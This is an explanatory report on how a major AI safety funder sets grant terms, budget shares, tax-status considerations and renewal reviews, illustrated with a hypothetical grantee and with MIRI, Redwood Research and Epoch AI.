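Coefficient Giving's AI staff increasingly expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, within the next few years. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, it described even arrival within 20 years as sooner than expected.

The new expectation is a reason to give large amounts quickly. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money is worth more today than in two years. Delays also matter more, because a three-month renewal investigation takes up 8% of the remaining time if only three years remain.

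It is a weaker reason to commit for many years. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year that advances in AI make Larkfield's research plan obsolete. The plan then has a 56% chance of still being useful at the start of the third year and a 32% chance at the start of the fifth. A five-year grant paid in equal amounts would set aside 40% of the money for the last two years, when the plan would probably be out of date. General support reduces the problem because Larkfield could change the plan on its own, but the funder might by then prefer a different team.

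A funder that believes this should therefore prefer to make large grants with fairly short terms. Recent grants partly fit this. Redwood Research's latest grant, of more than $70 million, is for two years, but Epoch AI's is for three. Open Philanthropy also made three-year grants when the expected date was much further away, such as the $3.75 million grant described in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The public record doesn't show that nearer forecast dates have led to shorter grants.

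Coefficient Giving is also uncertain about its forecasts. It thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer, and only one of its AI teams plans specifically for the next few years. If the forecasts are wrong, a grantee that grew quickly on a two-year grant will need a very large renewal to keep its staff.

The funder's own money could also shrink. In October 2026, Austin Chen asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that funders such as Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, so they could lose money just when their grantees needed renewals. A long grant paid in advance would protect a grantee from this better than a promise of later payments. Another commenter replied that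 safety funding might matter less if AI had stalled.

### Endowments

An endowment is the extreme case of a long-term grant. The funder gives a large sum once, with no renewal to refuse later, and the recipient decides how fast to spend it.

In a forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's announcement that Good Ventures would stop funding several kinds of work, one participant suggested that Good Ventures endow a legally independent organisation that would make its own grants. This would spread decisions among more funders. If the organisation funded something strange, Good Ventures could also say that it had no control over the choice.

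Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed the same thing, and that his team had correctly told him this answer would not satisfy critics. In the eyes of the world, he wrote, "We are ultimately responsible for the grants downstream of our decisions". As an example, he said many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, and the only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported him. A public statement explaining this helped only slightly.

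Oliver Habryka, who runs the former grantee Lightcone Infrastructure, agreed that Good Ventures would still take the blame. He supported an endowment anyway, because it would add a truly independent funder, which Moskovitz had said he wanted. Habryka accepted that Moskovitz could choose to use his own money to protect his reputation, but did not think this was a good argument on altruistic grounds. Moskovitz said he was sympathetic and might return to the idea in some years if attracting enough other donors proved impossible.

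Moskovitz's objection is strongest against endowing a grantmaker, because nobody can predict what grants it will make. It applies less to an organisation such as Larkfield, which does one kind of work. The Boudin example also weakens the objection as an argument against long grants, since an ordinary grant caused that trouble. A funder that gives only short grants can stop funding a group it has come to dislike, but critics may still associate the funder with what the group does next.

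For a funder with short timelines, the larger problem with an endowment is slow spending. If Larkfield drew 5% a year, it would need a $20 million endowment to replace $1 million a year. After three years it would have spent only $3 million. The other $17 million could have paid for more work in the period that Coefficient Giving considers most urgent. Larkfield could spend the endowment faster, but the endowment would then be more like a very large multi-year grant, and Larkfield would eventually need to raise money again.

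## Deciding what share of a grantee's budget to cover

Open Philanthropy had no rule against paying more than half of a grantee's budget, though donors to AI safety groups commonly believed it did. Under such a rule, Larkfield, with its $2 million budget, would always have to find $1 million elsewhere, however good its work was. Open Philanthropy's staff worried about paying too large a share, but they often paid more than half anyway.

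### Where the 50% figure comes from

In 2015, Karnofsky was comfortable with seed grants covering a very large part of a team's budget, because they were meant to fund early work that might not lead to anything more. With larger grants, he worried that too much money from one source could make an organisation dependent. He thought providing that much might sometimes be necessary, and he did not say what percentage of a budget would be too much.

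GiveWell, a recipient, set a written 50% limit that same summer. In *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015), it limited how much of its own costs it would ask Good Ventures to pay. The old limit was 20% of GiveWell's operating budget. The new one was 20% of the cost of its work on top charities and 50% of the cost of the Open Philanthropy Project, which was still part of GiveWell. Each accounted for about half of GiveWell's expenses, so Good Ventures could pay for roughly 35% overall. The policy didn't cover Open Philanthropy's grants to anyone else, though it may have helped the 50% figure to spread.

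In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, released on 26 August 2021 (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Karnofsky rejected a fixed limit on the share of a grantee's budget that Open Philanthropy covers. Asked about a 50% rule of thumb, he said it had "always just been a nervousness thing". Open Philanthropy paid more than half of the budget of many effective altruism groups. "We're 95% sometimes," he added, without naming the groups.

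Karnofsky has since left, so the interview doesn't show what Coefficient Giving does today. The nearest thing to a current 50% rule is in another programme's call for proposals, for groups that encourage effective giving. Coefficient Giving aims to provide "at most 50%" of operational funding for more established organisations in that programme and is willing to cover a larger share for newer ones. This follows the 2015 distinction between seed grants and later support, but adds a specific percentage. The AI programme doesn't seem to have published an equivalent.

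### The fair-share calculation

In the same interview, Karnofsky described a way to choose a share without a fixed limit. Open Philanthropy sometimes estimated how much money could plausibly support an organisation, then paid in proportion to its own part of that money. The steps are:

1. List the funders that might support the grantee.
2. Estimate how much each has to give, and add the amounts up.
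3. Divide Open Philanthropy's amount by the total.
4. Multiply the result by the grantee's budget.

If Open Philanthropy had $200 million and the other possible funders had $100 million between them, its fair share would be two thirds. Karnofsky said its fair share was often about that but might fall considerably in future. He was counting "longtermist" money, from donors who focus on humanity's long-run future. He didn't say whether staff measured yearly giving or total wealth, which could give quite different results.

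The estimates in the digest of AI safety funders used in the first section allow a rough calculation of yearly giving. The table includes the seven funders that, by the digest's estimates, will give at least $20 million in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
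| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | $535 million | $1,770 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 75% | 56% |

For Larkfield, the fair share falls from about $1.5 million to $1.13 million, even though Coefficient Giving's spending has more than doubled. Including four smaller funders from the digest would lower the 2025 share to about 72% and hardly change the 2026 share.

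These totals include funders that may not be an option for Larkfield. Schmidt Sciences mostly supports academic research, so it probably wouldn't consider Larkfield. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a charity that tests OpenAI's models may prefer not to take the foundation's money. Without those two, the 2026 total is $1.5 billion and Coefficient Giving's share is two thirds, or $1.33 million of Larkfield's budget. If Macroscopic, which focuses on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, also ruled Larkfield out, the share would rise to 71%.

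The forecasts are rough as well. Longview's $350 million comes from doubling the growth in its grants over half a year. If Longview gave half as much, Coefficient Giving's share of the $1.5 billion pool would rise from 67% to 75%. Some of the money may also be counted twice, because Lightcone Commons draws on both Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

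Larger changes could come from people who got rich from shares in AI companies. The next table starts with the $1.5 billion pool and adds hypothetical amounts of new yearly giving.

| New money per year | Coefficient Giving's share | Larkfield's grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | $1.33 million |
| $500 million, given independently | 50% | $1 million |
| $1.5 billion, given independently | 33% | $0.67 million |
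| $500 million, given through Coefficient Giving | 75% | $1.5 million |

The last row matters because Coefficient Giving now advises several donors. If the new donors follow its staff's recommendations, Larkfield could lose three quarters of its income after one unfavourable investigation. If they decide independently, the 75% overstates the risk.

New funding can also disappear. Discussing Open Philanthropy's 2024 announcement that Good Ventures would leave some areas, Moskovitz recalled that "it felt like plurality was happening" when FTX appeared. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had begun to fund many of the same causes before it collapsed in November 2022. A funder that calculated its fair share of a grantee's budget in the summer of 2022 would have counted on money that nobody could give a year later.

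Even if the forecasts are good, the other funders don't have to contribute. Larkfield would still have to raise the remaining $667,000, and it might fail because Longview preferred to fund something else.

### The public support test

US tax law gives charities a separate reason to avoid relying on one donor. A charity counts as a private foundation unless it qualifies for another category. Universities and hospitals qualify because of what they do. A research group such as Larkfield usually has to pass the public support test, which measures how much of its money comes from a broad set of sources.

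An AI policy group that lost public charity status would face the tax on lobbying, and foundations would generally have to exercise expenditure responsibility over their grants to it.

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a charity passes the public support test if at least one third of its support comes from government, the general public and other public charities. The calculation covers the current tax year and the four before it. Nonprofit Brief, which checked the IRS's rules in November 2026, gives the same threshold in *The Public Support Test* (2026).

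One large donor can't supply the third alone, because gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over the five years. Anything above that still counts in the total, so it lowers the percentage that is public support. Spouses and the entities they control count as one donor, so personal gifts from Tuna or Moskovitz would probably share a single 2% allowance with the Good Ventures Foundation. The limit doesn't apply to money from government or from publicly supported charities.

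Take a charity that receives $10 million over five years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $8 million of it, and the other $2 million came from many small donors, none of whom gave more than $200,000. The result depends on which body paid the $8 million:

| Who pays the $8 million | Amount that counts | With the small donors | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $0.2 million | $2.2 million | 22% |
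| A donor-advised fund | $8 million | $10 million | 100% |
| Donor-advised fund $1.2 million, foundation $6.8 million | $1.4 million | $3.4 million | 34% |

The charity fails the one-third test in the first row and passes in the other two. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts as public support and that money from the Good Ventures Foundation or the Coefficient Giving Action Fund doesn't, though the IRS lets the first 2% count.

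The difference arises because the public charity that hosts a donor-advised fund owns the money and makes the grant itself. However, according to Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), the 2% limit applies if a donor earmarked the public charity's money for the recipient. Even so, grants from donor-advised funds have continued to count in full.

The US government has considered changing this. National Law Review describes a 2017 IRS notice that proposed tracing each grant from a donor-advised fund back to the original donor and applying the 2% limit. The charity in the example would then have 22% public support whichever body paid. EY (2025) reported that the government had dropped the question from its 2025–2026 guidance plan, and that it was unclear whether work on it would continue. A charity that passes the public support test only because of the current treatment still has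 some reason to find other donors.

#### If a charity falls below one third

At 22%, the charity can still qualify, because the IRS accepts public support of 10% or more if the "facts and circumstances" show that the charity is publicly supported. The IRS considers whether the charity has a real and continuous programme for raising money from the public, government or other public charities. It also considers how varied the charity's donors are, whether its board represents the public's interests and whether it serves the public directly. A small technical research group with three AI researchers on its board may struggle to show much of this.

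Another rich donor adds little to the support that counts. If the other $2 million came from two individuals who gave $1 million each, only $200,000 from each would count. Together with the foundation's $200,000, that makes $600,000, or 6%, and the charity would fail both tests. With three independent funders, it would be safer than before if one of them left, but its tax calculation would be worse.

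New charities qualify automatically for their first five tax years, though the IRS advises them to track the percentage from the start. After that, a charity that passes in one year also qualifies for the next, which gives it a year's warning.

A charity that uses accrual accounting reports the present value of a multi-year grant when it receives the award, so nearly all of a three-year grant can enter the calculation in its first year. The rules allow a charity to leave out an "unusual grant", a large and unexpected gift that would endanger its status. A routine renewal probably wouldn't qualify, because the charity would have expected it.

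If all of a charity's other money counts as public support, a private foundation can provide about 69% of the charity's funding before public support falls below one third. Grants from a donor-advised fund have no such ceiling. Since Coefficient Giving can pay through either, the tax rules don't explain a general 50% limit.

### The costs of depending on one funder

Karnofsky thought that having a single funder made a grantee less accountable and less free. The grantee answers to only one group, and worries that if it angers that group it could lose everything, with no other donors to turn to. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing him, said that such a funder in effect becomes the director's line manager, though it probably knows far less about the organisation. Wiblin had some experience of the problem, since Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, where he worked.

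Suppose Larkfield wants to publish a report that criticises a policy its main funder supports. If that funder pays 95% of the budget and leaves, Larkfield has $100,000 a year and has to close or start again. If the funder pays half and leaves, Larkfield keeps $1 million a year and perhaps half its staff. A general support grant leaves Larkfield legally free to publish in both cases, but its director might quietly drop the report if the funder pays 95%.

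Dependence also burdens the funder. In 2024 Open Philanthropy described the field's heavy reliance on Good Ventures as "a structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. It expected that having more donors would make funding more stable, partly by reducing the time and energy Good Ventures had to spend dealing with its disproportionate size.

### The costs of a limit

A limit on Coefficient Giving's share protects Larkfield only if other donors exist. Suppose Larkfield plans a $2 million budget but can raise only $600,000 from other donors. If Coefficient Giving pays half of the planned budget, Larkfield has $1.6 million. If Coefficient Giving instead limits its grant to half of what Larkfield actually receives, it can give only $600,000, and Larkfield has $1.2 million. The $400,000 shortfall from other donors then leaves Larkfield $800,000 below its planned budget.

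The stricter version is also why some small donors thought that Open Philanthropy in effect matched their gifts. With a binding 50% limit, Open Philanthropy would give one more dollar for each extra dollar from other donors. With a binding limit of two thirds, it would give two. Karnofsky agreed that outside gifts had some multiplier effect but doubted that it was one-to-one. Under a fair share, the funder sets its amount in advance, so it gives nothing more that year when a small donor adds a dollar. The extra dollar helps by making the grantee less dependent on the funder.

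Outside donors may also misread a partial grant. If Open Philanthropy, as the largest funder, covers only 60% of a budget, they may conclude that its experts thought the other 40% wasn't worth funding. Melanie Basnak, who works there, has said this conclusion would be wrong for effective giving organisations. Staff often limit their share deliberately to encourage a wider range of donors. They assess the organisation on its full projected costs, so even a partial grant means they think it clears their bar at its full budget.

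That is useful for a donor who has read Basnak's explanation. AI grant summaries rarely explain the grant amount, so a donor to Larkfield couldn't tell whether a gap in its funding was deliberate or came from a project that staff had turned down.

#### Funders that wait for each other

Two funders that both like Larkfield may each hope the other will pay. In 2015 Karnofsky wrote that, all else equal, other funders' interest in an approach made Open Philanthropy less interested, because it wanted to support good work that would otherwise struggle to raise money. This makes sense for one funder, but if Longview reasoned the same way, both would have a motive to wait while Larkfield ran down its reserves.

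Fair share reduces the problem because each funder can work out its contribution before the other decides. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2015 preference for neglected work, because a funder that looks for groups nobody else will support should expect to pay nearly all of their costs, at least at first.

#### Paying for fundraising

A grantee also needs money to find more donors. Suppose Larkfield hires a fundraiser for $120,000 a year, and the first large gift arrives after 12 months. If the main grant covers two thirds of research costs and nothing else, Larkfield has to pay the salary from reserves or have its director raise money instead of managing the research. A funder that wants its share to fall could add the first year's salary to the grant, which would raise its share for that year but might lower it later.

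Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure has accused Open Philanthropy of failing to make this kind of investment. In the 2024 discussion, he wrote that it had declined to pay for his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to help new donors give money away. He said staff had also discouraged him from doing that work.

Another participant thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for these systems himself, since he already gave through them and money from Open Philanthropy would have made them look like one more channel for its own grants. Habryka answered that he had asked for development and running costs, not money to pass on, but accepted that leaving Tallinn to pay wasn't "a crazy decision". Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had dissuaded Habryka, and took "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. Habryka's account is only one grantee's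 description of private conversations, but Moskovitz agreed with him that having Good Ventures as the only funder made it harder to attract others.

### The 2023 matching offer

Open Philanthropy tried a more direct method in 2023 with EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds. Its Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects, many in AI safety, and its EA Infrastructure Fund supports the effective altruism community. According to EA Funds, over the previous year Open Philanthropy had provided a substantial part of both funds' budgets and paid EA Funds' operating costs.

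For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 to every $1 that other people gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. A fund that raised $1.75 million would receive the full match, for a total of $5.25 million. Open Philanthropy would provide two thirds of that total. Karnofsky had given the same fraction for many fair-share calculations, though the match ratio may have been unrelated to them.

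The change was meant to help the funds rely less on Open Philanthropy, and it involved leadership as well as money. EA Funds announced that the chairs of both funds, who had joined Open Philanthropy's staff, would step down over the following months.

A match gives small donors a clear reason to give if the funder would otherwise keep the money. It also makes the size of the funder's grant depend on the grantee's fundraising, which may have little to do with the quality of its work. EA Funds expected to spend much more of its time on fundraising and to turn down some applications it thought promising.

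By 21 December 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had used its whole match, but the Infrastructure Fund had reached only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million and was likely to miss the deadline at the end of January.

Open Philanthropy later recorded two grants to EA Funds totalling $5,026,513, partly for operating expenses and partly for the two funds to give away. These grants probably include the matching money, since the full match for one fund and $1.3 million for the other would come to $4.8 million. If so, Open Philanthropy was still paying some of EA Funds' running costs while EA Funds was trying to become more independent of it.

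A charity can also depend on one funder more than its direct grants show, because that funder may support the charity's other grantmakers. Suppose Larkfield had received 50% of its budget from Open Philanthropy and 20% from the Long-Term Future Fund while the match was running. If two thirds of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, then Open Philanthropy would have supplied about 63% of Larkfield's budget, directly or through the fund.

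## Checking progress and applying for a renewal

After Larkfield's grant arrives, the grant investigator at Coefficient Giving will probably get in touch about every six months, by phone or with a short form. At these check-ins, staff ask about progress, problems and anything they were still unsure of when they approved the grant. Small grants may have no check-ins, while a few grants have more frequent ones or formal reporting. In the farm animal programme, Coefficient Giving tells grantees not to prepare presentations or reports, though staff may suggest topics beforehand.

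The calls are informal, but they matter. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, wrote that they played a central part in Open Philanthropy's decisions about whether to renew a grant, and for how much. The organisation had first expected to review every grant in depth and publish the results. It gave up that plan because many of its grants were long shots, and tracking each one closely taught staff little. Investigators instead recorded three things:

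- **Updates** are developments that raise or lower the impact staff expect from the grant. Publishing a paper or filling a post counts as an update.
- **Lessons** are changes in how the investigator thinks about giving. Most grants produce none.
- **Impact** means a major milestone that staff are reasonably confident made the world better or worse.

### Compliance reports

Most grantees do not have to write a formal report. The law sometimes requires one, typically for grants to individuals, companies or foreign organisations without US tax-exempt status, and for grants that involve lobbying. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts one of Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds, requires reports when it pays a grant under expenditure responsibility.

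These reports play no part in renewal decisions because their purpose is to show the foundation that the grantee spent the money on charitable work and on the purpose of the grant. A grantee can easily meet that standard with work that does too little good to justify another grant. Coefficient Giving typically doesn't see the reports, and it advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible.

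If Larkfield describes its best result only in a compliance report, the person who decides whether to recommend a renewal may never hear about it.

### The renewal application

Not every grant can be renewed; one-off project grants in the farm animal programme, for example, usually can't. As an eligible grant nears its end date, staff begin a new investigation. This investigation resembles the original one but focuses on progress since the last grant and the case for more funding.

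For renewals, staff often skip the early approval stage, called "Strong Interest", if the new grant isn't significantly larger than the old one. At that stage, an investigator writes up initial thoughts and gets a senior colleague's agreement before asking the applicant for detailed information. This is less necessary for a renewal because staff already know the grantee.

The 2018 procedure also required investigators to revisit the questions they had raised in the original investigation and score their own predictions. Suppose Larkfield's investigator had predicted a 70% chance that Larkfield would finish its test of AI systems within a year, and a 30% chance that an AI company would adopt the test. At renewal, the investigator would record whether each event had happened. Two predictions are too few to assess anyone's judgement, but after a few hundred, Open Philanthropy could check whether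 events that staff called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

The fullest written requirements for a renewal are those of the farm animal programme, which asks for:

- a budget for the next two years
- the main accomplishments of the current grant period, with evidence of progress towards the grant's goals
- goals for the next two years, with key results to measure progress.

Applicants may submit a lower and a higher budget, but the lower one must not exceed the budget in their most recent grant. If Larkfield's last budget was $2 million, it could submit one for $2 million and another for $3 million. Staff could then see what the extra $1 million would fund, and could approve the renewal without the expansion. After reading the application, an investigator arranges a meeting and asks follow-up questions.

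Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published an equivalent guide for AI grantees. On its general process page, it recommends the farm animal guide to readers who want to see how a particular team works. An AI grantee could reasonably prepare the same documents, but its programme officer may want something different.

The higher budget may matter more in AI. Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that renewals have "a special focus on ambitiously scaling-up the best performers".

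#### When to start

The farm animal programme aims to start the formal renewal investigation at least three months before the grant closes. That can still leave a gap in funding, because the programme may take up to three months to decide on a new application, and payment takes more time. The table shows when the new money would arrive, relative to the closing date, if the investigation starts 90 days before the grant closes and payment then takes the median time for 2024.

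| Grantee | Approval to payment | Decision takes 60 days | Decision takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nonprofit | 22 days | 8 days before | 22 days after |
| Nonprofit outside the US | 40 days | 10 days after | 40 days after |
| US university | 50 days | 20 days after | 50 days after |
| University outside the US | 76 days | 46 days after | 76 days after |

If Coefficient Giving pays $1 million a year towards Larkfield's costs, a 22-day gap leaves Larkfield about $60,000 short. A charity with reserves can cover that easily, but a new one may have to delay hiring or miss a payroll. Extending the old grant provides more time but no new funds, so it helps only if some of the money is left.

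### Measurable targets and long horizons

Karnofsky argued in 2015 that how to evaluate a grant depends on the case. GiveWell's top charities used money in ways that were fairly easy to count and backed by good evidence, so staff set clear expectations and checked progress regularly. For riskier, long-term work, he was willing to accept much more uncertainty. The goals staff wrote down for such grants were often long-term or very general.

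He knew the alternative from GiveWell's experience as a grantee of the Hewlett Foundation, which generally asked GiveWell to set measurable goals each year and report on the previous year's goals.

Yearly targets work badly for policy groups because the results depend on other people and may come long after the grant ends. A group might spend two years drafting an AI law that a legislature passes in the fourth year, or abandons after an election. The group can report how many meetings it held, but a target for meetings would reward it for holding more of them, whether or not they were useful. Research has a similar problem. Larkfield can count its papers, but the count is a poor measure of whether they made AI systems safer.

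Karnofsky quoted an essay on advocacy that recommended other evidence, including an organisation's ability to adapt and its reputation among people who work on the same policies. The essay also advised grant officers to follow the politics closely enough to make informed judgements. Assessing grantees this way requires more knowledge of the field than checking whether they met a target.

Long-shot research is hard to judge even when a success would be easy to recognize. Suppose a strong research team has a 20% chance of a major result during one grant, a weak team has a 5% chance, and the investigator thinks Larkfield is equally likely to be either. If Larkfield has no major result, the probability that it is strong falls only from 50% to 46%. A funder that renewed only after major results would drop 80% of its strong teams along with 95% of its weak ones.

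Results can be misleading even when a grant has a clear target. Open Philanthropy funded Protect the People, a group that helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The group placed 58 farmers in 2016 against a goal of 150. Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant, largely because American farmers had shown less interest than expected and the visa process had been harder. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms secured 59 visas for Haitian farmers. Davis accepted that staff might have ended the funding too soon, though it was also possible that the programme no longer needed their money.

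### Faster decisions in 2026

Under the standard procedure, the investigator's manager and senior leadership must approve each proposed grant. In 2026, Coefficient Giving began requiring only one sign-off besides the investigator's for typical AI and biosecurity grants, to move decisions closer to the staff who know most about each grant. It also shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar, the minimum expected value for money it requires of a grant. Renewals for strong grantees should benefit, since staff have already seen their work.

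The changes can't help a grantee whose investigation hasn't started. In May 2026, Muehlhauser explained why some organisations still had funding gaps even though his colleagues thought they were performing well. Some were waiting for a renewal or expansion, but nobody had time to investigate them soon. Others had recently found ways to use more money, and staff couldn't recheck every grantee's needs every few months.

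His team was also putting more effort into creating new organisations, which takes far more staff time per dollar than renewals. Faster investigations may have shortened the queue since then, but Coefficient Giving hasn't published waiting times for AI renewals.

Fewer approvals also mean fewer people who could notice a mistake. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If one other person signs off on most of those grants, most of them depend on the judgement of two people.

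### How renewals go wrong

#### The decision comes late

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, applied for more funding in 2023. According to its head, Oliver Habryka, six months of delays followed, and then staff at Open Philanthropy, its main funder, unexpectedly told him they would fund only LessWrong, without having asked what his other projects would cost. Lightcone had spent months planning around those projects. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including $370,000 as an exit grant for the other work.

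Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, came closer to running out of money. In 2025 it launched an urgent public appeal and blamed the timing largely on slow responses from funders. A refusal from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was itself short of money, caused the crisis. Apart also admitted that it had expanded on the assumption that its funding would keep growing. A faster answer from Open Philanthropy might have given Apart more time to adjust, but wouldn't have filled the gap unless it came with a grant.

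#### The goals are too vague to check

A weakness of Open Philanthropy's plan for reviewing its OpenAI grant was that two well-informed people could have looked at the same events and disagreed about whether OpenAI was a significant positive force. The forecast for Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley was better because it included a spending level, a date and a probability.

Vague goals also hurt grantees. When Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, it expressed doubts in its letter about the group's political skills and lobbying record but gave no benchmark for either. A grantee seeking a renewal could face the same problem, though this application was not for one. The group's director argued that with clear targets he could have changed his plans or declined the work. He wanted funders to score applications against published criteria, as he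 had done for homelessness services, while remaining free to overrule the score.

One grantmaker objected that advocacy groups would inflate their numbers, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. That is a good reason not to pay for meetings, but it is only a weak objection to telling a grantee what would count as success. Larkfield's investigator could share three or four predictions at the start of the grant and still use judgement at the end.

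#### One person knows the grantee

For a time after November 2022, Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked primarily on funding technical AI safety research. In her hiring post *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023), she wrote that a well-staffed programme would have time to review what large grants had achieved, but that her team had "absolutely nowhere near that level of coverage". Peter Favaloro, who later set up a second team, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the programme, though he had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

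If only one investigator handles a grantee, a misunderstanding may go uncorrected. Apart reported that it often learned about funders' doubts only after they had decided, when it was too late to answer them. Under the 2018 practice of having investigators score their own predictions, the person who argued for the first grant also judges how well it went, and may be slow to admit a mistake. This weakness is inferred from the procedure, not from a documented failure. Staff turnover could instead leave the grantee with a new investigator who has the notes but wasn't part of the years of conversations.

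Check-ins can't fully solve this, because the grantee has a reason to hide bad news from the person who will recommend or refuse its renewal. Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* acknowledges that fear of losing money made honest criticism hard to get. Staff asked direct questions, ran a survey that allowed anonymity, and sought critical feedback from other funders.

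The same guidance encouraged programme officers to tell grantees their real chances of renewal and the criteria for the decision. Larkfield should ideally have that conversation at a check-in at least a year before the money runs out, so that it has time to respond to any serious doubts the investigator has or look for other donors.

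## What renewals have rewarded: MIRI, Redwood Research and Epoch AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the best-documented series of renewals of any AI grantee. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and spent its early years mainly writing and speaking about the dangers of AI smarter than people. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to mathematical research on how to make such AI safe. Open Philanthropy increased its support from $500,000 a year in 2016 to about $4.4 million a year in 2020, although its staff had strong doubts about the research and never said publicly that they had changed their minds.

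Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, and Epoch AI received much larger renewals in 2026, with much shorter public explanations.

| Grantee | Awarded | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.3 million |
| MIRI | February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.9 million |
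| Redwood | 2021 | $9,420,000 | none stated | – |
| Redwood | August 2022 | $10,700,000 | 18 months | $7.1 million |
| Redwood | 2023 | $5,300,000 | none stated | – |
| Redwood | 2026 | over $70,000,000 | 2 years | over $35 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68,000,000 | 3 years | $22.7 million |

The last three MIRI grants overlap, so in some years MIRI received more than the average for any one of them.

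### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI worked outside universities on problems that often didn't fit any academic field, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its work. Open Philanthropy therefore set up an unusually thorough review. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, concentrated on the research.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. This would help the funder judge what an additional researcher might contribute and avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

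Four of the five results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, somebody who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi should think it equally likely to be a 3 or a 5, though the answer is already fixed. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. MIRI thought people would need a theory of such reasoning to understand an AI smarter than themselves, and so to make it safe.

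The review had several parts:

- Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each.
- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers.
- Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research plan and its relevance to AI safety.
- Dewey and Christiano alone assessed the fifth result, "logical induction", which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential.

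Staff and advisers then met for a day and concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research plan had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work they might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Reviewers mostly found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Staff compared the combined work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Their advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, though the five results were only part of its work.

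#### MIRI's prediction

Before the reviews, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the probabilities he had given for the outside reviewers' verdicts:

| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% |
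| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 25% | 65% | 10% |

The overall result was close to Soares's forecast, except on the last paper. He had given it only a 10% chance of a good verdict, but its outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its research. But a funder can't accept this argument from every applicant, because a group that had made no progress could make it too. Staff recorded MIRI's warning and went ahead with the reviews because they saw no better way to answer the question.

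Soares had a more specific complaint, that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had assessed the first two papers in the table separately when he had counted them as one result. One paper gave a way to keep probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two statements known to exclude each other never add up to more than 100%. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in pi. The simplest versions of the two methods didn't work together, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Soares agreed that neither paper was very interesting alone.

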